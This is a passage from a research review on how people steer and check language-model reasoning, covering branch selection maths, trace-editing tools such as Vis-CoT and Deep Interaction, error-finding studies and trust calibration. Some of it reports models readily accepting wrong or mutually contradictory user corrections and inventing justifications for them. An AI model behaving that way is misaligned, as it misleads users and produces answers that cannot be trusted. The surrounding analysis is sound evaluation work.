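Suppose the model writes three independent branches, each with a 60% chance of being right. All three are wrong in 6.4% of cases (0.4³), so at least one is right in 93.6%. A person who picks a right branch in 80% of those cases gets 74.9% of answers right overall, and one who does so in 70% gets 65.5%. A majority vote that needs at least two right branches gets 64.8%.

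The 70% picker does little better than chance. A random pick is right in 60% of all cases, and in 64.1% of the cases where at least one branch is right. If the wrong branches never agree, a single right branch ties with two wrong ones instead of losing to them. When these ties are broken at random, the vote is right in 74.4% of all cases, about as often as the 80% picker.

Branches from one model are rarely independent. If three branches, each right 60% of the time, always gave the same answer, at least one would be right only 60% of the time, and choosing among them could not help. The dependence is weaker if half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each branch is right on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each branch is still right 60% of the time on average, but the right branches cluster on the easy questions.

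| | Independent branches | Mix of easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three branches is right | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Random pick | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Person picks a right branch 70% of the time | 65.5% | 58.0% |
| Person picks a right branch 80% of the time | 74.9% | 66.2% |
| Majority vote, two or more right | 64.8% | 59.4% |

In the mixed case, the 70% picker does worse than chance. On the hard questions, the majority vote is right only 21.6% of the time, although 65.7% of these questions have at least one right branch. A good judge can therefore gain most by overruling the majority on hard questions, but has to accept the majority answer on easy ones.

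The same trade-off applies to software judges. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that a judging model's rankings could identify right answers that were outnumbered among eight candidates. But on questions where most but not all of the candidates were right, accuracy was 3.22 percentage points lower with the judge than with voting. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) kept the candidate answers to 198 science questions the same and changed only the method of picking one. Accuracy in the baseline condition ranged from 5.6% to 17.7%, depending on the method.

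### How well people pick from a model's suggestions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the product, although participants used an ordinary chat rather than a tree. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked what care the patient needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

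When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the rate fell to between 66% and 73%, partly because people left out symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers named a relevant condition, so even when the model had suggested one, participants named one about half the time at most.

The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than picking from the suggestions at random. The control group did better than the people who used a model.

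Newer models might give clearer advice, and their suggestions might be easier to compare in a tree than across several messages. But showing the reasoning behind each option could also make a wrong one more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a model. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Contradictions between branches might have a similar effect, if users notice them.

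### The Vis-CoT experiment

Vis-CoT lets people correct a reasoning trace, so they can also reach answers that the model did not propose. Pather and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in computer science or a related field and randomly assigned them to Vis-CoT or one of two control groups. In the main control group, people could read the model's reasoning but only accept its answer or have it write a whole new solution. In the other, the model gave an answer without reasoning.

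The tasks came from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts), and 100 planning problems that the researchers wrote, such as scheduling a conference. For StrategyQA and the planning problems, an answer counted as correct only if human evaluators also found the reasoning valid.

| | Answer only | Read, accept or regenerate | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
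| GSM8K | 51.4% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| StrategyQA | 63.2% | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning | 45.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| Average time per task | not reported | 410.5 s | 285.2 s |
| Usability, out of 100 | not reported | 65.5 | 88.2 |
| Trust, out of 5 | not reported | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Vis-CoT reduced errors by between two thirds and three quarters compared with the main control condition. Users intervened 2.1 times per task on average. They were faster when the first solution was wrong, because they could repair it instead of starting again, but slower when it was already right.

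These effects are large, but the experiment does not show that the interface caused them, because it did not test participants without the model. Computer science students can do school arithmetic, so a participant might have worked out the answer and then edited the trace until it agreed. The 91.7% would then mostly measure the students' arithmetic, and they might have scored higher working alone with pen and paper.

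Pather and colleagues also don't say how many problems each person solved. The full GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, which would take more than 100 hours at the average Vis-CoT pace, so the participants probably saw only a sample. Without the sample size or a margin of error, readers can't tell how precise the percentages are.

The Vis-CoT study used Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023. Schröppel found that Llama 3.3, a later model of the same size, solved 95.3% of GSM8K without human help, which is more than people and Llama 2 achieved together with Vis-CoT. The Vis-CoT result may still apply to harder problems on which current models fail about a quarter of the time, but users would also find the model's reasoning on those problems harder to correct.

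Schröppel's own user study was less encouraging. Eighty people each checked four of Llama 3.3's solutions, two right and two wrong, and gave feedback on any mistakes they found. Half saw ordinary reasoning text and half saw the tagged steps. Only 37 people correctly recognized at least one mistake. Among them, each person's feedback corrected, on average, 60% of the wrong answers with ordinary text and 36% with tagged steps.

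This difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the tags did harm, but the study also found no sign that they helped people correct the model. The tagged solutions were about three times as long, which may be one reason. Vis-CoT has other editing tools, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but Schröppel's study had more participants and a better model.

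### Deep Interaction: editing the reasoning and starting again

The largest set of results on correcting a model's reasoning comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*. Their system treats the reasoning as a document that the user can revise, but then gives the model a condensed version instead of the edited text itself:

1. The user changes, deletes or adds text in the model's reasoning.
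2. A program compares the old and new versions and splits the text into the part before the edit, the edit, and the part after it.
3. The program marks the edit with asterisks so that it stands out. In the part before it, the program hides the numbers and cuts repetition and stock phrases such as "to solve this".
4. It deletes the part after the edit, except for section headings, because that text may depend on the mistake.
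5. A second model, called the reprompter, condenses what is left into a short set of hints.
6. The original model receives the question and the hints, without the earlier conversation, and solves the problem again.

The rewording is meant to keep models from repeating their old mistake, which they tended to do in preliminary tests when the edited text was too similar to what they had written before.

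In one example, two objects weighing 10 N and 6 N hang from the same string, which runs over pulleys. The task is to find the force in the string and the net force on the lighter object. The model assumed that the objects were not accelerating, calculated two different values for the force in the string, and averaged them to get 8 N. In an edit, the user explained that the heavier object would pull the lighter one along, that both would have the same acceleration, and that a net force of 4 N would be divided between them in proportion to their masses. The reprompter shortened this explanation and replaced the 4 N with a remark that the net force is a difference. The model then solved the problem on the first attempt.

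Zhou and colleagues call this a simple revision without computational hints, but someone who can write that edit has already solved most of the physics problem. The lighter object has 6/16 of the total mass, so the net force on it is 1.5 N and the force in the string is 7.5 N.

The researchers compared editing with sending the model corrections in follow-up messages. Their main test set, STEM20K, has 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Gaokao-MM has questions with images from Chinese university entrance exams. In the expert condition, professionals could also do part of the calculation by hand.

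| | No correction | Follow-up messages | Editing | Editing with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM20K, one round | 54.2% | 65.2% | 74.9% | 82.4% |
| STEM20K, up to four rounds | 54.2% | 80.4% | 86.7% | 92.4% |
| Gaokao-MM, one round | 68.0% | 80.8% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| Gaokao-MM, up to four rounds | 68.0% | 88.9% | 93.4% | 96.6% |

After one round on STEM20K, follow-up messages repaired 24% of the wrong answers and editing repaired 45%. The gap between the two methods shrank from 9.7 percentage points to 6.3 over four rounds. With the same interface, expert help added 7.5 points in the first round, so the user's knowledge mattered almost as much as switching from messages to editing.

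The absolute scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran each test twice and counted a question as solved if either run succeeded. Editing helped a small model less, perhaps because it could not use a good hint. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reached 41.8% accuracy on Gaokao-MM after one round of editing, compared with 40.6% after one round of messages.

Most of the corrections came from software. Zhou and colleagues built a simulated user, QAgent, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference solution, writes feedback if the answer is wrong, and stops if it is right. Huang and colleagues had already found that using an answer key in this way can make self-correction look effective when it isn't.

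The researchers checked how realistic QAgent was by comparing it with university students on 200 problems that the model had at first got wrong. Within two rounds, the model corrected 50 answers with QAgent's help and 58 with the students' help. Within four rounds, it corrected 150 and 172. This suggests that QAgent's results don't overstate what strong students can do on such problems. It is weaker evidence about people who don't know the subject or who have to decide for themselves whether the answer is wrong.

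Simulated users can be misleading even without an answer key. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients in their medical study, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. The simulated patients and the real participants also did well on different scenarios.

In a separate comparison, feedback from outside the model helped clearly more than self-correction, but Deep Interaction was only slightly better than a method that gave outside feedback through step-by-step interaction. All methods started at 81.6% accuracy. After five rounds, Deep Interaction reached 96.8% and the step-by-step method 96.1%, while two methods in which the model corrected itself reached 90.6% and 87.3%. After four rounds, the step-by-step method had been ahead of Deep Interaction by 0.1 points.

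How the program processes an edit also affects whether the correction succeeds. In tests on Gaokao-MM, leaving out the text processing reduced successful corrections by 23%, and leaving out the reprompter reduced them by 18%. An interface that only pasted the edited reasoning back into the context might therefore lose much of the advantage over a follow-up message.

However, the reprompter can distort what the user wrote. It preserved the user's correction in 87.2% of 617 cases. Corrections worked 89.0% of the time when it preserved them, compared with 69.6% when it didn't. An interface of this kind should let users read the reprompter's hints before the model receives them.

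Zhou and colleagues also ran a preliminary study with real users. Participants spent less time per correction when editing than when writing messages (14.2 versus 19.7) and were more satisfied with the results (8.5 versus 7.1). These figures measure speed and satisfaction, so they don't show whether ordinary users reach better answers.

### When the user's correction is wrong

A user can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the model's accuracy is a, the user repairs a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones, then the accuracy after correction is

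a′ = a + (1 − a) · f − a · h.

A user who repairs 40% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones would raise accuracy from 60% to 73%. If the model were already right 95.3% of the time, like Llama 3.3 on GSM8K, the same user would lower accuracy to 92.4%, because there are more right answers to spoil. To improve on such a model, a user would have to repair wrong answers at more than 20 times the rate at which they spoil right ones.

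Neither of the main experiments measures h. The Vis-CoT scores combine repaired and spoiled answers, so some users may have spoiled right answers even though accuracy rose overall. In the tests with QAgent, h is zero by design, because the simulated user never tries to correct a right answer. A real user sometimes would, which would make the gains in the table smaller.

Two of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues publish with their paper show how readily a model follows a bad correction. In the first, a triangle shrinks to half its size around the origin, and the task is to find where the point (−3, 4) ends up. The expected answer is (1.5, −2), on the opposite side of the origin. The model answered (−1.5, 2), on the same side. The feedback was to change only the sign of the second coordinate, so the model answered (−1.5, −2). That answer would be wrong for either side, because the point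 isn't on the line through the original point and the origin. The model gave the expected answer only after a second correction.

The other conversation is about two power sources and a graph of voltage against current. According to the first piece of feedback, a steeper line means a higher internal resistance, but according to the second, it means a lower one. The model accepted both. Its solution assumed that voltage was on the vertical axis, in which case the first rule is correct. But the second rule led it to the expected answer, probably because it had also misread which line was steeper and the two mistakes cancelled out. A test of only the final answer would count this as a success.

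The feedback in both cases came in messages. Editing could make the problem worse, because Deep Interaction highlights the user's text and removes the reasoning that might contradict it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong correction and invent a justification for it. Pather and colleagues have a similar concern about users who already have a wrong answer in mind, and suggest that the model should ask for a reason when an edit conflicts strongly with its own reasoning. That would preserve some right answers, but it could also make it harder to correct a model that tends to keep its wrong answers.

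### Are people and models better together?

Research on other kinds of human-AI teams gives some idea of what to expect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

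The result depended on who was better to begin with. Teams beat both of their members when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people saw an AI's prediction and made the final decision:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
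| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones have no good basis for overruling the AI.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and there were signs that the disadvantage might be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. But the same researchers have since studied generative AI and still found the disadvantage. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

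The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never test the AI alone. Without the outliers, that figure shrinks to −0.20. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies agree, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as an accident.

Choosing a branch is a decision task, and in the 2024 review human-AI teams made worse decisions than the better member alone (g = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but too uncertain to rule out zero. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways.

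If the pattern carries over to reasoning trees, steering should help most when users contribute something they know better than the model, as when the traveler in iToT typed in existing plans for the second day in Barcelona. Someone choosing between three proofs in an unfamiliar area of mathematics is more like the people judging hotel reviews, and might get better answers by letting the model choose.

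### Separating the interface from knowledge and computation

An answer may improve after a person steers the search because the interface helped, because the person already knew the answer, or because the model got another attempt. An experiment can separate these explanations by adding the following conditions.

| Extra condition | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The person solves the problem without the model | how much the person already knew |
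| The model gets the same number of tokens, and a vote or verifier picks the answer | the benefit of extra computation |
| The model writes again from the same point, without the user's text | the benefit of another attempt |
| The person sends the same correction as an ordinary message | the benefit of editing |
| The person reads the same reasoning as plain text | the benefit of the display |
| Another model steers through the same interface | what a person adds |

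Existing studies cover only parts of this list. Bean and colleagues tested people alone and the models alone. Zhou and colleagues compared editing with messages, mostly using a simulated user. Schröppel compared two displays.

In *Beyond Model Scaling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the last condition. They trained a small reasoning model to pause when it wrote words such as "wait", which often mark the start of a check or a new approach. At each pause, a person or a larger language model judged whether the reasoning was sound and complete, and told the small model to continue, stop or revise. The person and the larger model used the same criteria.

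On six sets of 90 questions in mathematics, science and programming, accuracy averaged 67.9% with human feedback and 68.5% with feedback from the larger model. Human feedback led to more correct answers on two sets and fewer on four, with a difference of at most five questions. The original model averaged 51.9% without feedback, but some of the improvement came from the training. In a separate test on competition mathematics, feedback from the larger model lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 40.0% to 33.8%.

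Human guidance did not beat automated revision in another study either, despite its title. In *Context Over Compute Human-in-the-Loop Outperforms Iterative Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Interview Answer Quality* (2026), the ratings of 50 job interview answers rose by an average of 0.64 points with human involvement and 0.58 with automated revision, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants became more confident and rated their answers more authentic, which may matter more to someone preparing for an interview than a small gain in the rating.

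In both studies, a model could do the person's job reasonably well. The comparison would be fairer to people if the task depended on information only they had, such as a preference or a fact about their workplace. The experimenters would then have to include the same information in the automated condition's first prompt. Otherwise the person would do better because they knew more, and the experiment wouldn't show whether a tree is a good way to pass that knowledge on.

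The experiments would also have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent answers in each condition. They would need only about 75 to detect an effect as large as the one reported for Vis-CoT on GSM8K. Several answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

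## Can people find the faulty step in the reasoning they are shown?

To prune well, a user has to find the faulty step and leave the correct steps alone. Experiments measure detection, which is the share of faulty solutions that people mark as wrong; localization, which is how often they name the faulty step; and false alarms, which are correct steps or solutions that they mark as wrong. Someone who marked everything as wrong would have perfect detection but would also prune every correct branch.

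### An interactive graph compared with plain text

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Deep Interaction team) tested 125 university students on solutions to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Each student saw ten solutions. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of inserted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused unit. The students judged whether each solution was right and, if not, named the faulty step.

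Each student used one of four formats: plain text, highlighted text shown one step at a time, simple computer code, or a graph with quantities as nodes and operations as the lines between them.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Named the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
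| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. The interactive formats also did not differ significantly from one another in how well students judged the solutions. They shared several features, including a summary of the problem and a fixed color for each quantity. These features may explain much of the improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence for the graph layout in particular.

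The first column is also hard to interpret because nine out of ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format, so an interface that only made people more suspicious would have looked better. The second column is stronger evidence because each solution had four to seven steps, which makes it harder to identify the faulty step by suspicion alone. The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgments per format.

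The paper's statistics also appear to contain a mistake. It reports the same overall test result for three different measures (judging solutions, naming the faulty step, and time), which is very unlikely. But the direct comparisons between formats have their own results, which support the improvement in accuracy.

### Six ways of writing a solution

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) included many more correct solutions in their study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that require several facts, using six prompting methods. They kept only the problems that GPT-5 got right with all six methods, then inserted one error into some of the solutions.

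In the error-finding task, each of the fifty participants saw one problem with all six kinds of solution, some correct and some faulty. Plan-and-solve writes a plan before carrying it out. Least-to-most divides the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. The template method adapts a general solution for problems of the same type.

| Format | False alarms on correct solutions | Faulty solutions flagged | Right step, among those who named one | Voted most helpful overall |
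|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Majority vote over several chains | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan-and-solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Least-to-most | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
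| Template | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

In every format, people flagged more than 90% of the faulty solutions. The formats differed more in how often people could locate the error. Nearly everyone who named a step in a plain chain of thought named the right one, compared with only 57.1% for plan-and-solve, the format with the most votes. This may be because a wrong number in the plan appears again when the model carries out the plan, so people have two steps to choose from.

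The false-alarm rates are much less certain. Least-to-most had five false alarms and plain chain of thought had two. If the formats were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The false alarms also include answers of "I cannot determine", so some of these people were unsure rather than wrong.

People did better with plain chain of thought than with least-to-most, but when asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning had gone wrong, 13 chose least-to-most and 10 chose plain chain of thought.

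The two experiments changed different things, so their findings about structure do not necessarily conflict. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how people could view it, while Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote and showed it as fixed text. Quite possibly, colors and step-by-step controls help people check a solution, while plans and sub-questions give them more text to check. A display that made people more suspicious would also have raised accuracy in the first experiment but caused more false alarms in the second.

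Neither experiment tested a tree of alternatives. Lim and colleagues did not include a tree format, and the graph in the other study showed the quantities in one solution. The results therefore apply most directly to interfaces such as Vis-CoT, where the user inspects a single trace. They apply less directly to iToT, where the user also has to compare steps that could all be correct.

### What a false alarm costs

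If a person wrongly rejects a correct branch with probability q and judges n correct branches independently, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With five correct branches, the chance of losing at least one is 69% at the least-to-most rate of 20.8% and 33% at the plain chain-of-thought rate of 7.7%. The user would lose an average of about one correct branch in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

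These estimates are rough because they rest on so few judgments. Within the 95% margins of error, the chance of losing a branch could be from about 38% to 93% with least-to-most and from 10% to 75% with plain chain of thought. The judgments may also not be independent. If a few suspicious people raise most of the false alarms, most users would lose no branches and a few would lose several.

Wrongly pruning a branch matters most when no other correct branch survives, as in the Game of 24 example. Suppose only one of five branches is correct and the user flags faulty branches at the rates in the table. The user would keep the correct branch and remove all four others 65% of the time with plain chain of thought and 57% of the time with least-to-most. This gap is much smaller than the one between 33% and 69%, partly because people flagged slightly more of the faulty solutions with least-to-most.

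False alarms also become more likely as a trace gets longer. A user who wrongly flags one in 50 correct steps has a 33% chance of flagging at least one step in a trace of 20 correct steps. In Vis-CoT, pruning a wrongly flagged step would also remove everything after it.

### Harder problems and natural errors

In both experiments, the researchers inserted errors into short solutions. Natural errors in harder problems are difficult to locate even for experts. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the first error in solutions from 12 open models. Three experts checked each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more and kept the solution only if three experts agreed.

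| Problem set | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, correct solutions | Right final answer but a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH, competition problems | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The experts agreed less on faulty solutions partly because they had to choose the same step, whereas for a correct solution they only had to agree that there was no error. The percentages also leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, mostly because too few experts agreed, so agreement across all the solutions was lower. The non-experts in Tyen and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly, but on simple tasks such as sorting words.

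The experts found it hard to judge a step when they did not know how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which someone steering a model on a new problem does not have. A user who checks only the final answer would also miss many errors, because about half the solutions with a right final answer on the hardest set contained a faulty step (last column).

Checking solutions from stronger models takes even longer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Trained annotators, most with advanced degrees, took about 90 minutes to grade each solution, whereas the students judging school arithmetic needed about a minute. Reviewing the grades took another 63 minutes per solution. At 90 minutes each, grading five branches would take seven and a half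 hours, not counting the review.

Software can flag suspicious steps so that people have fewer to check. Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's error detector on 13 long traces with natural errors, which contained 1,171 checkable sentences. The detector found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. At those rates, in a trace with 10 faulty sentences, it would find eight and also flag about 18 correct ones. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found fewer of the faulty sentences, 66%, but 43% of the sentences it flagged were faulty.

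The developers chose to catch more errors and accept more false alarms, because a user can dismiss a false alarm but may never find an unflagged error. This is reasonable for a tool that only displays errors, but it would be risky in an interface that let users prune every flagged step with one click.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces with naturally occurring errors. In one trace, a mathematics student started from the final answer and followed the highlighted links back to a subtraction in which the model had failed to reduce a digit after borrowing from it. In the other, about baseball statistics, a participant noticed that the model had introduced a number with "but I'm not sure" and later used it as if it were established. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But the study had no comparison group and reported ratings rather than the number of errors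 people found. Some participants also complained that the lines between steps became impossible to follow when there were many.

An error that a reader finds may not affect the final answer. In ReasoningFlow's data, Lee and colleagues found that a minority of errors had a path to the final answer, and about a third of those still led to a correct one. People are also poor at guessing which steps influenced the model. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured how changes to one step affected later ones, then asked people to identify the influential step. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A user can therefore correctly identify a false step but misjudge the effect of removing it.

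### AI checkers and expert reviewers

In research mathematics, AI systems now find errors that other reviewers miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints by OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held. In another AI-assisted proof, OSVerify found an error that broke the argument after three reviews by other AI systems had found nothing.

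*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, which proposes possible errors in one stage and tests whether they are real in another. It aims to reject bad solutions without discarding good ones, so that experts with little time have fewer to review. The same two stages could work for a reasoning tree. Software would suggest which branches to prune, and a separate check would remove false alarms before the user sees them.

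An expert can still help by checking the errors that an AI judge reports. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 and rejected three. In those three cases, the judge had compared the AI's proof with a longer human one and reported a missing case. The statement to be proved did not include that case, so the AI's proof was complete. A user could make the same mistake by pruning a branch because it covers less than another one.

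The experts were given the judge's explanation of each error, and checking an explanation is much easier than finding an error in an unmarked proof. They also checked only a sample of the proofs the judge had passed, so the figures do not measure how many errors it missed. Expert judgments can also be wrong, and *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) concludes that human reviewers are essential but that others must be able to inspect and revise their verdicts.

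When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program verifies every step, so nobody needs to search for a faulty one. But the formal statement may differ from the problem the user meant to solve, so the user should check it before inspecting the branches of the search. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers of a formal proof in kinetic theory found a statement that was true only in a trivial sense. An audit of Lean test problems found hundreds of defects, including missing assumptions and conditions that nothing could satisfy.

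### When the model knows more than the user

People find far fewer errors when they are learning the subject and nobody asks them to judge each answer. Li, Song and colleagues studied people learning introductory statistics with a chatbot designed to sometimes give wrong information (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). The 177 participants could use a textbook and web search. Every response had a button for reporting problems, and participants were offered a small bonus for using it. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

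Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, but their practice results suggest that many missed them. Participants who saw errors answered 25% to 30% of the related problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% in the group without errors. Some checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner may know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better.

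*Confirmation bias* examined what happens when people know that the model is usually right. Its first experiment gave 192 people two-choice questions on medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The questions were chosen so that the model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model, significantly below the 75% they would have got by accepting its direct answers.

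When the model's direct answer was wrong, people still answered correctly in 72 cases (38%). *Confirmation bias* also examined these conversations and found that the model had switched to the right answer in 20 of them. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. The overall score implies that people also got about 18% of the questions wrong when the model's direct answer was right. There were three times as many of those questions, so these errors outnumbered the 72 correct answers.

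Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which is the closest this experiment came to showing competing branches. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but they were also less inclined to follow it in general. Seeing alternatives can help people notice errors, but it also gives them more reasons to reject a right answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not see the arguments. The study's main test found no significant benefit, and 73% was no better than the model alone.

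Outside information may help, depending on the source. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that chatbot users who consulted other AI systems tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This is a correlation, and people who consult several systems may differ in other ways. A second system can also make the same mistake as the first.

Interfaces can prompt users to check each line without telling them whether it is right. KAIST Wonder Lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that adds short questions to individual sentences, based on common kinds of false claims in AI answers. The sixteen people who tried it became significantly better at filtering out false claims. They also took longer and reported more mental effort than with a tool in which a model judged the claims. In a tree with dozens of thoughts, such questions would probably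 be practical only on the branch the user is about to accept or remove.

A less demanding option is to shorten the text. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the statistics study, found that a less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors in logic. They did not consult other sources more often, however, so they could still easily miss a false claim that fits the rest of the argument.

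## Do people gain control and well-placed trust?

People can overlook a faulty step and still feel in control of the reasoning. Studies of steering often ask users how much control they had and how much they trust the result. Neither rating measures whether the edits worked or whether users were right to trust the model. The table separates four things that these studies tend to merge.

| | What it means | How to measure it |
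|---|---|---|
| Felt control | users believe they can direct the reasoning | a rating after the task |
| Actual control | users' edits change the output as they intended | repeated runs with and without the edit |
| Trust | users are willing to rely on the model | a rating, or the share of answers they accept |
| Calibrated trust | users rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong | acceptance of right answers compared with acceptance of wrong ones |

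*It makes you think* (2025) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting incorrect recommendations from an AI. Rejecting correct ones is the opposite mistake. Suppose a model is right half the time. Someone who accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones trusts it highly but judges only 50% of its answers correctly. Someone who accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones trusts it less but judges 70% correctly. A trust rating alone, such as the 4.6 out of 5 that Vis-CoT's users gave, therefore doesn't show how well people judge a model's answers.

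### Hippo's user study

*Interactive Reasoning* provides the most direct evidence on whether people feel in control. Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a baseline that showed the model's reasoning as ordinary text. They could edit the baseline text too, because the designers thought the result of a comparison with fixed text would be obvious.

Each person worked on two personal dilemmas, one with each system. In one, parents with cognitive decline struggle to manage their money but get upset when offered help. In the other, a close friend who often stays over keeps eating the host's food and using the host's things without asking. After reading the model's answer, participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equal.

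| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Intended future use | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
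| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The first five differences are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, though the difference in confidence is only just significant. Running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this, Holm's method, would leave only control and sense-making significant. The last four ratings also rose, and Hippo may have changed these too, since a study of 16 people can reliably detect only fairly large effects.

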